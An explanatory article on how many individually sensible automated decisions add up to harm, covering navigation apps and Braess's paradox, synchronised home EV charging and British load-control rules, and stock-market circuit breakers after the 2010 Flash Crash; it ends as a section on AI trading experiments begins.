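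The city then opens a free link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one, so short that crossing it takes no time. Drivers can now use both narrow roads and skip both wide ones. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, less than the 45 minutes on a wide road, so the link is every driver's fastest choice. Each trip now takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, so nobody does, and the 4,000 drivers together lose 1,000 hours every morning.

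*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook, explains such results by externalities, the harm that one person's decision does to people who had no say in it. In its example, each car on a narrow road delays every other car by 0.6 seconds, but with 4,000 cars, each car causes 40 minutes of delay in total. The textbook calls the drivers in this standard model "greedy" because they will switch routes to save a minute even if that delays everyone else by an hour in total.

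### What routing software adds

The 80-minute result requires drivers to know about the link and how long it takes. Without an app, many people take the route they already know. An app gives more drivers full information and the same advice. The table is based on the assumption that only app users take the link and that other drivers split evenly between the two old routes.

| App users | Their time (minutes) | Other drivers' time (minutes) | Average (minutes) |
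|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 65 | 65 |
| 500 | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 2,000 | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 3,000 | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 4,000 | 80 | – | 80 |

The app's advice is correct in every row, since its users arrive sooner than they would by an old route. Average travel time falls slightly until 500 people use the app. Above 1,000 users, it is longer than it would be without the link. Drivers without the app lose time from the first user onwards.

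### Where the apps send traffic

Researchers have mostly had to study this effect in simulations. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) point out in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* that a company experimenting on real roads would see only its own users, and nobody could repeat the experiment under the same traffic.

*Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design* (2017) modelled Pasadena, California, where the I-210 freeway runs between parallel town roads. As the share of drivers with routing apps rose, traffic moved from the freeway to the town roads, until all the routes took equally long at a share of about 17%. Town roads, which have traffic lights and stop signs, handle through traffic less efficiently than a freeway.

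Cornacchia's team simulated morning peak traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, basing the trips on GPS records from private cars. They requested routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom services. For each service, they raised the share of drivers following its advice from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and ran the simulation ten times at each step with different drivers.

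In heavy traffic, the apps reduced carbon dioxide emissions when few drivers used them, but the benefit usually shrank at higher levels of use. In Florence, the reduction was largest when 70 to 80% of drivers followed the advice. In Rome, the share of drivers that gave the largest reduction ranged from 20% for Bing Maps to 70% for TomTom's fuel-saving service, and at high levels of use four services raised emissions 0.5 to 9.1% above the level without apps. Results were better in Milan, where Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19 to 22% when everyone used them.

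When every driver used an app, cars travelled on up to 14% fewer different stretches of road. Traffic gathered on motorways and main roads, which make up about 6% of the network. In Florence, these roads' share of emissions rose from 18% to 36%. In the Pasadena model, by contrast, traffic leaves the freeway as more people use apps. This is probably due in part to the studies' different assumptions about drivers without an app. In the Italian model, these drivers misjudge the travel time on each road by a random factor of up to five, which spreads them over many streets. This assumption may also make the apps look better than they would against experienced commuters, although the researchers got consistent results with factors of up to three and seven.

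Using several competing apps did not help, because the routes they recommend overlap by 76% on average. On an artificial grid of streets where all cars travelled in one direction, emissions kept falling as more drivers took the fastest route. The improvement levelled off when two streams of traffic crossed in the middle. The apps in these tests used typical traffic conditions, not live ones. Live rerouting might spread cars out when a road fills up, but Cornacchia and colleagues expect the feedback between apps and drivers to make the concentration worse.

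### Company and independent estimates of fuel savings

Google's estimates are more favourable. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (2021), the company's simulation of Salt Lake City, used data from people who had agreed to share their location history. It estimated that live navigation cut travel time by 6.5% and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7%. The comparison covers only the vehicles that followed the app's routes, so it omits the effects on everyone else. In the Braess example with 2,000 app users, those users' trips are five minutes shorter than before the link existed, but the average driver's trip is two and a half minutes longer.

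Google Maps also offers fuel-efficient routes, which may be slightly slower. Google's *New Maps updates to help you get around Europe more sustainably* reports that people use these routes for 500 million trips a month and that they avoided more than 2.7 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2024. That would be about 0.45 kilograms per trip, or roughly a fifth of a litre of petrol. In Brazil, Google estimates that 45 million users saved 2.1 million litres in September 2025, which is less than 50 millilitres each. According to Green Car Reports, Google compares the fuel used on the route people drove with the fuel they would probably have used on the fastest route. This method adds up savings trip by trip and does not show whether the diverted cars slowed other traffic.

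Independent researchers also find that fuel-saving routes reduce fuel use on individual trips. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) cites a study in which such routing cut fuel consumption by about 5%. But in the Italian simulations, the gains from TomTom's fuel-saving service, like those from the other services, shrank once many drivers took the same efficient roads. The simulations did not include Google's fuel-efficient routing, because outside researchers could not access it.

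### Closing streets and publishing traffic plans

*POTs* (2018), a paper on how people can defend themselves against optimising software, describes a town that briefly and illegally closed its streets to non-local traffic to stop Waze drivers. The paper proposes changing the streets instead, so that the way through town takes longer than the highway and the app no longer recommends it. It calculates which changes would do this with the least disturbance to residents. The calculation relies on a guess about Waze's algorithm, and a town that succeeds may push the cars into the next town.

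A neighbourhood can also negotiate with the company. Israel National News' *Har Nof streets to be marked closed on Shabbat in Waze* reports that a religious neighbourhood in Jerusalem has arranged for Waze to show its streets as closed on the Sabbath. Drivers had been entering despite barriers. The administration added barriers and signs at the entrances, so the closure does not depend on the app alone.

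EU law now gives road authorities a more general way to influence the apps. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/670* (2022), which has applied since January 2025, requires traffic information services to include any traffic circulation plan that an authority publishes in machine-readable form. These plans set out permanent measures for steering traffic around recurring problems. The regulation does not require authorities to draw up plans, and it does not specify how much weight apps must give them when choosing routes.

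Road authorities may also ask the services for traffic data, on fair and reasonable licence terms but not necessarily for free. But until the end of 2027, the obligations on real-time traffic data cover only motorways and other major roads, so they do little to help a mayor find out how many cars an app sends down a residential street.

### Trials of coordinated advice

An app could lower total travel time by spreading drivers over several routes. In the Braess example, average travel time is lowest when 500 drivers use the link and 3,500 use routes that take 22.5 minutes longer. On real networks, the extra time for individual drivers can be much smaller. In one study cited by *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems*, the best routing for drivers as a whole cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30% and changed individual journeys by only one to three minutes.

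Amsterdam tried a mild form of this in 2015. An app called Superroute based its advice on each road's spare capacity and the advice it had already given, and sometimes recommended a route up to three minutes slower than the fastest. *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial* (Wilmink, Jonkers and colleagues, 2017) reports that nearly 20,000 people used the app at least once. In about half of the 15,577 trips the researchers could assess, the driver followed the advice fully or substantially.

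The trial had no measurable effect on traffic. Too few users were on any one road at the same time, and congestion was growing anyway as the economy recovered. In a separate model, such advice cut total delay by 2.4 to 3.4% if 10% of drivers followed it, and by 21 to 31% if 90% did. This contrasts with the shrinking benefits in the Italian simulations, but the model assumes that app users always follow the advice. The evaluation was also not independent, because the evaluators belonged to the consortium that developed the app.

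SOCRATES 2.0, a project co-funded by the European Commission, brought competing companies and road authorities together to test shared traffic services. Its partners included TomTom, HERE, BMW and six road authorities, according to ERTICO, a European transport partnership. The tests involved 9,000 road users in the Amsterdam, Antwerp, Copenhagen and Munich areas, according to NDW, the Dutch body for road-traffic data. In Antwerp, Be-Mobile used its navigation app to direct some drivers from the Kennedy tunnel to the Liefkenshoek tunnel whenever the authorities lowered the toll there. The lower toll gave drivers their own reason to accept the detour.

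The partners also appointed an independent assessor to measure the combined effect. *Assessor* (Rodrigues, Huisken and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Amsterdam companies reported each week how many drivers had received advice, how many had probably changed their route, and why the companies had rejected some requests to reroute people. The assessor checked these reports and combined them with data on speeds and traffic volumes. Because the assessor passed on only what each company had agreed to share, competitors did not have to show each other all their data. The partners used the results to decide on changes every month. This is close to oversight of the combined effect, but the authorities could not force a company to accept a request.

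Navigation companies have a reason to refuse coordinated rerouting. *Optimising Network Traffic Flow with Cooperative Traffic Management in the Amsterdam Region* (2020) explains that rerouting works best before a jam forms, which conflicts with the services' short-term goals. A user sent on a detour around a jam that never happens may well switch to another app. Centrally coordinated charging of electric cars is easier, since most owners don't mind when the battery charges as long as it is full by morning. imec (2024), a Belgian research centre, has worked on the same conflict in OptiRoutS, a project on route advice that takes costs to society into account. The project also looked for a lasting way to align the interests of drivers, companies and authorities.

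### The French rules on navigation services

France's 2021 climate law limits the combined effect of route suggestions. Navigation services must not favour mass use of secondary roads not meant for heavy through traffic, or favour only travel by private car. They must also show low-emission zone restrictions, tell users about limits on heavy vehicles and rank suggested routes by environmental impact.

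A decree of August 2022 specifies how services must display emissions. According to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, services must show the greenhouse gases for each route next to its time and distance, without the user having to look for them. They may put figures for nitrogen oxides and fine particles behind a link. Climate Change Laws of the World's *Decree No 2022-1119 relating to digital travel assistance services* (2022) lists Google Maps and Waze among the services covered.

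The emissions figure in a navigation app helps a driver compare routes or decide whether to take the train. It does not include the delay the car causes to others, and it cannot show whether thousands of people are choosing the same low-emission road.

The rule on secondary roads addresses the cumulative effect directly, but it is much harder to check. No single recommendation breaks it, because "massive use" only arises from many of them. An inspector would need to know how many drivers an app sends along a road, and the law doesn't specify how many make the use "massive".

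The same law gave local transport authorities a right to data from the services, but this right was not yet working in early 2023. EU privacy rules require users' consent for data collected through trackers, which could leave the authorities with few and unrepresentative trips. The French government's *Décret relatif aux conditions d'application de l'article L.1214-8-3 du code des transports*, a draft from late 2024, would avoid this by having the services first anonymise the data, which would include each trip's positions, times and speeds. But authorities could use the data only to promote alternatives to the car and evaluate that policy, so even a complete record of trips might not help to enforce the rule on secondary roads.

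### Who can see and change the total

The navigation company knows which routes it recommended and often whether its users took them, but not what other drivers did. The road authority can count all the cars on a street but doesn't know which came because of an app. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest comparing actual traffic with a simulation in which nobody uses a navigation app. Obtaining the companies' data is harder than finding enough computing power for the simulation. *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) describes a simulator that runs a day of 19 million trips in the San Francisco Bay Area in three minutes.

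Legal power is also divided. A town controls its own streets within the limits of higher law, the navigation company controls the algorithm, and only national or EU lawmakers can impose duties on the company.

Every driver can override a navigation app. Centrum.cz's *Skryté přepínače v Google Mapách ušetří pokuty i nervy* describes a test drive from Prague to Moravia on which Google Maps chose winding district roads over the motorway, although the driver had asked for the fastest route. A setting that prefers fuel-efficient routes was on, as it is by default in Europe. Switching it off puts that driver back on the motorway but removes only one car from the villages along the district roads.

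In the Braess example, a driver who ignores the app and takes an old route needs 85 minutes instead of 80. Drivers who abandon the link save time only if more than 1,000 of them do so together and divide evenly between the old routes. If exactly 1,000 do this, their trips still take 80 minutes, and each of them could save ten minutes by returning to the link.

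## Home car chargers that switch on together

An electric car that starts charging at two in the morning is as full by breakfast as one that started at ten the evening before. Its owner loses nothing by waiting, whereas a driver who avoids the fastest road loses time. But the owner has no incentive to wait. When electricity gets cheaper at ten, every owner can save money by charging then, and their software starts the cars at that exact second.

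### How a cheap hour lines up the chargers

Ten neighbours come home at half-hour intervals between 5 p.m. and 9.30 p.m. and plug in their cars, each of which needs three hours at 7 kilowatts (kW). At most six cars charge at the same time, drawing 42 kW. If the price drops at 10 p.m. and all ten cars wait for it, they draw 70 kW together until 1 a.m. The electricity company wanted the cars to charge at night, when power stations have spare capacity, but the peak charging load on the street's wires and transformer is now two-thirds higher.

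In *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) measured such a surge, which they call a "shadow peak", in Alberta, Canada. Shadow peaks could occur in many places. In 2023, 45% of US households lived in the area of a utility that offered a time-of-use rate, with fixed cheap and expensive hours, and most electric cars let their owners schedule charging through an app.

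Better prices would not easily solve the problem. Prices that change every hour with the wholesale market would probably make the surge worse, according to Bailey and colleagues, because there would be fewer cheap hours for cars to charge in. A price that reflected the load on each transformer would work in theory, but it would have to differ from household to household, and customers and regulators would probably resist it.

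### How large a transformer has to be

The transformer at the end of the line often serves fewer than a dozen homes. To choose its size, a planner needs to know how high their combined demand may rise. Bailey and colleagues use a rule that Boiteux and Stasi published in 1964:

q_T = Σ (q̄ᵢ + λKᵢσᵢ)

Here q_T is the capacity the transformer needs, and the sum runs over all its homes. For each home i, q̄ᵢ is the average demand at the peak, and σᵢ is the standard deviation of that demand, a measure of how much it varies. Kᵢ is the correlation between the home's demand and the whole group's. The planner chooses the safety margin λ, and a larger λ makes overloads rarer.

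Each home's covariance with the total demand is Kᵢσᵢσ_total, and these covariances sum to the variance of the total. Dividing by σ_total gives σ_total = ΣKᵢσᵢ. The rule therefore gives the sum of the average demands plus λ standard deviations of the total.

Electric cars raise σᵢ, since a home without one typically draws between 0.5 and 5 kW over the day and a home charger alone draws 5 to 12 kW. Chargers that switch on in the same cheap hour also raise Kᵢ. Take ten identical homes with an average demand of 2 kW, a standard deviation of 3 kW and a λ of 2. K is one over the square root of the effective number of independent homes. If the homes' demands are independent, that number is ten, so K is 0.32 and the transformer needs 20 + 2 × 0.32 × 30 = 39 kW. A correlation of 0.2 between any two homes raises K to 0.53 and the required capacity by a third, to 52 kW, even though the homes use no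 more electricity.

### The Alberta experiment

The researchers worked with the distribution company FortisAlberta and Optiwatt, a charging app, and recruited the owners of 202 electric cars, most of them near Edmonton and Calgary. Owners received 50 Canadian dollars for joining and another 100 for staying until the end of 2023. The app recorded their charging from April, and in July the researchers randomly assigned the cars to three groups.

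| Group | Cars | Payment for home charging | Who chose the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 62 | None | The owner |
| Off-peak | 70 | 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh), from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. and 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. | The owner |
| Managed | 70 | 3.5 cents per kWh at any hour | Optiwatt's software |

The payment lowered the variable part of the electricity price by about 19%. Owners in the managed group told the app how full the battery should be and when they wanted to leave, and the software had to meet both requests. They could press a "Charge Now" button, but lost that day's payment if they did.

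Few neighbours in Alberta own electric cars yet, so the researchers created virtual transformers, each serving ten cars from the same group as if they shared a street. Each day they gave every virtual transformer a random limit between 12 and 24 kW, then subtracted the typical demand of ten Fortis homes without electric cars. This left room for one to three chargers at a time. Any charging above the remaining capacity counted as a violation. If a transformer had 7 kW to spare and three cars each charged at 7 kW for an hour, the violation was 14 kWh.

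A violation does not mean a power cut, because real transformers can carry up to twice their rated load for a short time, though frequent overloading wears them out early. The researchers also chose tight limits more often than loose ones so that the managing software would have to act often enough. The number of violations is therefore a poor forecast for a real street, but the comparison between the groups is still fair.

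The off-peak payments shifted charging as intended. Violations in that group fell by 70% outside the two cheap periods but rose sharply from 10 p.m. The table gives the average violation in kWh per hour, calculated by adding each scheme's estimated effect to the group's earlier average.

| Group | Peak hours, before | Peak hours, after | Off-peak hours, before | Off-peak hours, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
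| Off-peak | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 1.68 |
| Managed | 1.09 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

In the group with off-peak payments, off-peak violations rose by 133%, to about 1.5 times the group's earlier peak-hour average. The working paper's introduction describes them as more than double the earlier peak level, but the averages in its results show a doubling only from the earlier off-peak level. Peak and off-peak hours each cover half the day, so the group's total violation for the day rose by about 10%. The payments therefore mostly moved the overload to a different time and concentrated it there. In the managed group, the day's total fell by nearly half, although the small decline in off-peak hours could be due to chance.

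The highest demand matters more than the average violation for sizing a transformer, and it doesn't depend on the limits the researchers chose. The average maximum demand on a virtual transformer was 24% higher with off-peak payments than in the control group, and 17% lower than in the control group with managed charging. The difference between the off-peak and control groups widened as the researchers put more cars on each transformer, so a trial on a street with two electric cars would understate the difference on streets with more.

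Managed charging worked because the software had both the limit on the virtual transformer and the time each owner needed the car. It staggered the charging and exceeded the limit only when the cars could not all be ready on time within it.

Real neighbours may resemble one another more than the strangers on a virtual transformer, for example because they commute at the same times. The researchers tested this by regrouping the cars in the control and off-peak groups by charging habits, and the effect of the off-peak payments hardly changed. The payments may also have been too small to show the full effect. The difference between peak and off-peak prices is 10 cents in British Columbia and 22 cents in Ontario. In 14 large US cities, Optiwatt users who reported having a time-of-use rate charged most at midnight, when many of these rates drop to their lowest price.

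### How owners reacted to central scheduling

Owners in the managed group overrode the schedule in 44 of 5,743 cases, or less than 1%. Most owners probably didn't mind waiting. Overriding meant losing the day's payment, but a typical charge of 22 kWh earned only about 77 cents, which can hardly explain why overrides were so rare.

However, 20 of the 70 cars in the managed group (29%) dropped out, compared with 9 of 70 in the off-peak group (13%) and 3 of 62 in the control group (5%). Nine of the 20 were Teslas that lost their connection because of password errors. For most of the experiment, Tesla offered no official connection for outside software. When Optiwatt tried repeatedly to reach a car, Tesla's system blocked Optiwatt and asked the owner for a new password. The owner then had to change the password in both systems, which these nine did not do. Managed charging had to contact the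 cars more often, so the fault affected this group most.

Without the nine, 11 of the other 61 managed cars dropped out (18%), and the difference from the off-peak group is no longer statistically significant. But the researchers concede that someone who was happy with the service might have bothered to reset the password, so they repeated the analysis as if every car that dropped out had charged like a randomly chosen control car from then on. The reduction in peak violations under managed charging shrank from 0.72 to 0.62 kWh per hour, and the advantage over off-peak payments at night barely changed.

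In December 2023 the researchers offered managed charging to the 59 owners still in the control group, with a one-time payment of $0, $75 or $150. Of the 35 who replied, 34 accepted, regardless of the amount, and 28 were still taking part six months later. The 24 who did not reply may have been less interested, and people who join a charging trial are probably more patient with this kind of software than the average driver.

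### The random delay in British chargers

Central scheduling needs a company that can reach every car and owners who stay connected. British law also requires a much simpler remedy that needs neither. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (UK Government, 2021) require new charge points for homes and workplaces to come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks, defined as 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. Owners can accept, change or remove these hours at first use or later. Default hours that begin at 10 p.m. would make chargers switch on together, just as a cheap rate does.

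The next regulation requires a charger to wait for a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen to the nearest second, whenever it is about to start or to raise or lower its power. The charger must also be capable of waiting up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum delay must be remotely adjustable. The owner can cancel the delay each time, unless this could endanger somebody. Chargers skip the delay if an equivalent one has already taken place, or while they provide certain rapid balancing services to the grid.

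Suppose 100,000 chargers of 7 kW are all due to start at midnight. Together they draw 700 megawatts (MW). If their start times are spread evenly over ten minutes, demand rises by about 1.2 MW each second (700 ÷ 600).

| Arrangement | Added in the first second | Added in each later second | All 700 MW on after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 700 MW | – | 1 second |
| Delay of up to 600 seconds | 1.2 MW | 1.2 MW | 10 minutes |
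| Delay of up to 1,800 seconds | 0.4 MW | 0.4 MW | 30 minutes |
| Up to 600 seconds, 10% of owners cancel | 71 MW | 1.05 MW | 10 minutes |

A grid has to match supply and demand at every moment. Its automatic reserves must absorb a sudden jump of 700 MW, but power stations and batteries can follow a steady rise over ten minutes. Random delays reliably produce a steady rise because each charger picks its delay independently. On average 167 chargers start each second, typically give or take 13. If the chargers all picked the same random number, the jump would still happen, a few minutes later.

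Like Cornell's heat-pump delay, the British delay slows the rise in demand but does not lower the peak. Before the Alberta payments began, a car charged at home for about four hours a day on average, so cars that start up to ten minutes apart still overlap for almost the whole time. If ten neighbours' chargers are due to start at 10 p.m., all ten are running by 10.10, and the street's transformer carries the same 70 kW as without the delay. The British rule protects the balance of the national grid, while the Alberta software protected the virtual street. A country with many electric cars may need both kinds of protection.

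### A licence for companies that control many devices

The charge point regulations put duties on those who sell the devices, but not on the companies that later send instructions to large numbers of them. The government expects these companies' business to grow. It wants 10 to 12 gigawatts of flexible demand from consumers by 2030, which is as much as 1.4 to 1.7 million 7 kW chargers draw at once.

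The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2026), published in August, sets out the government's solution, a load control licence issued by the energy regulator Ofgem. One kind of licence holder is the load controller, which creates the signals that change how an appliance uses power, or alters them to change their effect. The other is the company that has the contract with the household. The licence covers car chargers, heat pumps and home batteries, and sets minimum standards of fairness, transparency and cyber security.

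Whether a company counts as a load controller depends on the kind of message it sends.

| Message | Example | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Stop charging until midnight, then follow this schedule | Yes |
| Constraint | Stay below 5 kW between 5 and 7 p.m. | Yes |
| Incentive | A list of prices, from which the charger makes its own schedule | No |

The department reasons that a price does not control anything, because the appliance's settings determine how it responds. This distinction matters less for the total effect. The shadow peak in Alberta came from an incentive, and instructions to the cars prevented it. A supplier whose cheap rate starts a million chargers at midnight would not need a load control licence to publish that rate. It does need an electricity supply licence, and the random delay spreads out the start times, but neither rule prevents ten cars from overloading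 one transformer.

The government also intends to exempt load control that serves only the consumer, such as a manufacturer's online service that finds the cheapest hours for its customers' cars. Companies had warned that the draft covered too much. Of 31 respondents, 14 agreed with the proposed definition of a load controller and 11 disagreed. Some argued that manufacturers might remove smart features to avoid the rules, particularly because operating without a licence would be a crime. This concern is reasonable, since fewer smart chargers would mean more charging in the early evening. But a large manufacturer's service could start as many cars charging at once as a licensed company could. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, the consultation on the exemptions closed on 7 September 2026, and the government was also considering how to treat small companies.

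The government planned to lay the licence regulations before Parliament in autumn 2026, but by early December there was no report that it had done so. Applications are due to open in March 2027, and companies will need a licence from March 2028. If Ofgem has not decided on an application by then, the applicant receives the licence automatically. Similarly, a builder in the United States may fill a small wetland if the Army Corps of Engineers does not answer in time.

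### The 300 MW threshold

A separate bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, deals with the largest companies, because a fault or an attack at one of them could shift a great deal of demand at once. Under the bill, controlling household devices becomes an essential service for any company that could control 300 MW or more. The UK Government's *Large load controllers*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, explains that this capacity is calculated from the manufacturers' ratings. A company therefore reaches the threshold with about 43,000 chargers of 7 kW, even if only a few of them are ever in use at the same time. Counting every charger is sensible for a rule about attacks, since an attacker could try to switch on all of them.

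Companies above the threshold must take proportionate measures to protect their systems and report serious incidents to the regulators, who can inspect and fine them. In the paper's hypothetical example, the grid is already under strain when malware disables the control systems of a company that manages 500 MW, and demand suddenly drops. The random delay would soften an attack that sent stop commands to the chargers, because it also applies when a charger reduces its power. But an attacker who gained access to the remote setting might shorten the delay first.

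The threshold applies to each company separately. Ten companies that each control 290 MW would all stay below it, though together they would control 2,900 MW. Unless they shared software, a single attack would probably not reach all ten. In normal operation, however, they might all respond to the same wholesale price, which the threshold does not prevent.

The bill was still before Parliament in mid-November 2026 (Martin, 2026, *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). A House of Lords committee thought it fell short of the necessary security standards. Even after the bill passes, the 300 MW rule will need further regulations to take effect, and the government is considering a transition period.

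### What people decide and what they leave to the charger

Nobody approves individual charges in any of these schemes, and checking them would reveal as little as inspecting single thermostats. People make the decisions that apply to many charges at once. Ministers and Parliament set the peak hours and the length of the delay, electricity suppliers choose the cheap hours, and the local network company determines how much load a transformer can take. The owner decides when the car has to be ready. The charger sets the second it starts, and in a managed scheme the software also sets the order in which the cars charge.

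The owner's override works well in this arrangement. Someone who has to drive to a hospital at midnight can start charging immediately, and the total load barely changes as long as few people override at once. If all 100,000 owners in the example overrode their chargers as often as those in Alberta did, about 770 cars would start immediately, adding roughly 5 MW.

Setting a sensible limit also requires knowing how many chargers there are and where. Every seller in Britain must keep a register of the charge points it has sold in the past ten years, but these registers are separate. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Energy Independence Bill* (2026), a set of factsheets from November, includes one on an "asset visibility" obligation for installers, which would presumably help to fill this gap.

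The random delay will need to be reviewed as the number of cars grows. With a million chargers, demand could rise by almost 12 MW a second if the maximum delay is 600 seconds, or about 4 MW a second if it is extended to 1,800 seconds. Chargers must be able to accept this change remotely, but the regulation does not specify who should order it or what measured load should prompt it. Stock exchanges, by contrast, publish in advance the fall in prices at which they halt trading.

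## Automated trading and market-wide halts

A circuit breaker on a stock exchange pauses trading automatically once prices have moved by a published amount, so nobody has to decide during a crash whether to stop trading. Much of the current US system was introduced after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour that day, and a five-second pause in trading helped to end the fall.

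### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

*May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by staff of the US regulators for futures (the CFTC) and shares (the SEC), reconstructs the day. Prices were already falling because investors were worried about Greek government debt. At 2.32 p.m. a fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, which are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a further fall.

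The company used a program that sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High volume doesn't mean there are many people who want to buy. If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 4,500 in the next. If other programs then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 100,000, it sells 9,000, although no new buyer has appeared.

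The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. From 2.41 p.m. these programs resold contracts to reduce their holdings while selling from the large order continued, and the price fell about 3% in four minutes. In the last 15 seconds of the fall, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

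At 28 seconds past 2.45 p.m. the futures exchange's system stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to IFM, a US institute for financial education, the system is meant to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a certain level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. Buy orders built up, some of the selling pressure eased, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. A person can hardly react in five seconds, so programs probably placed most of the new orders.

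The same company had sold as many contracts earlier that year. That time, people and programs handled the order together and considered price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. In May the whole order took about 20 minutes.

Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too far, so that staff could check whether the data were right. This was sensible for any one firm, but so many stopped at once that few buyers were left. Some sell orders were then filled by token offers to buy, which nobody had expected to be used. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, took place at prices at least 60% away from their value minutes earlier, some at a penny or less.

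During the flash crash of May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9%, less than the 10% needed to trigger the market-wide circuit breaker. After 2.30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading.

### Who caused it

Press reports identified the fund company Waddell & Reed as the seller. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company replied that it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis as prices fell, and that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily. The earlier sale supports the second point, but that sale was much slower.

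*The Flash Crash*, by Andrei Kirilenko and co-authors, uses the exchange's records of individual trades to conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded as they had on the three previous days. An inspector who compared any one of their programs with its normal behaviour would therefore have found nothing unusual. For a short time, long-term traders wanted to sell far more than other long-term traders wanted to buy, and the remaining traders would buy the excess only at a much lower price.

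The regulators' report on the 2010 flash crash took almost five months and missed the possible role of Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London. In 2015 US authorities charged him with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and argued that these had added to the pressure on the E-mini on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. How much he contributed to the crash remains disputed.

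### Today's limits in the United States

In June 2010 the SEC approved the first trading pauses for individual stocks. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), all US exchanges had to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes. Trades at absurd prices could still happen before a pause began, so price bands replaced this rule from 2013. The exchanges also lowered the thresholds for market-wide halts and based them on the S&P 500.

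| What the rule measures | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the S&P 500 since the previous close | 7% | All shares stop for 15 minutes, unless it is 3.25 p.m. or later |
| The same | 13% | All shares stop for another 15 minutes, with the same exception |
| The same | 20% | The market closes for the day |
| Price of one share against its average over the last five minutes | 5% for most large shares, 10% for most others | Nobody can trade outside the band, and trading stops for five minutes if the price stays at its edge for 15 seconds |

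The price bands are wider for cheap shares and, in some cases, near the end of the day. They apply regardless of why a price moved or who moved it, so they limit a fall caused by a thousand small sellers just as they limit one caused by a single large seller. The half-acre wetland cap differs because it applies to each project separately.

Separate limits apply inside each firm. Since 2011 an SEC rule has required brokers to check orders against preset limits before they reach an exchange. The EU requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

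The failure at the US broker Knight Capital in August 2012 shows why the limits have to work without a person. A technician had installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight servers, and when the market opened, old code on the eighth began sending unwanted orders. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the opening, but nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made those send faulty orders too. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its employees could intervene and had more time than anyone had in 2010, but they did not understand what was wrong.

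### Whether halts calm markets

The best evidence for the market-wide halts comes from March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and other firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The index never reached the 13% limit, though on three of the four days it closed lower than when trading halted. The group was judging a system that its own members run, and nobody can observe how the market would have behaved without the halts.

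The prospect of a halt may also speed up selling. A fund that has to raise cash today may sell when the index is down 6%, because a halt at 7% could stop it from selling. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that traders may sell earlier for this reason, which makes prices more volatile and can make a halt more likely. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 fits the worry that market-wide halts can speed up selling. A new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after the index fell 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index reached both limits on the first day. Three days later, it fell from 5% to 7% within about two minutes of trading resuming after the first halt, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Bad economic news contributed, but investors also had a strong reason to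 sell quickly because the second limit was close to the first and would end trading for the day. In the United States, the first two limits are six percentage points apart, and trading resumes after both.

Pauses in single shares can cause a different kind of problem. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in 471 shares and funds. Many of the funds held baskets of shares, and dealers struggled to value a fund when they could not trade freely in both the fund and its contents.

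The right length of a halt depends on what traders have to find out. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the committee of experts advising the two regulators after the Flash Crash thought the five-second pause had worked well but could be too short after a major news event. The E-mini lacked buyers only briefly in 2010, whereas after bad news people need time to read and think.

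### Experiments with AI traders

The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules, but language models can read news and choose their own trades. Researchers have begun to test whether these models would all trade in the same direction.

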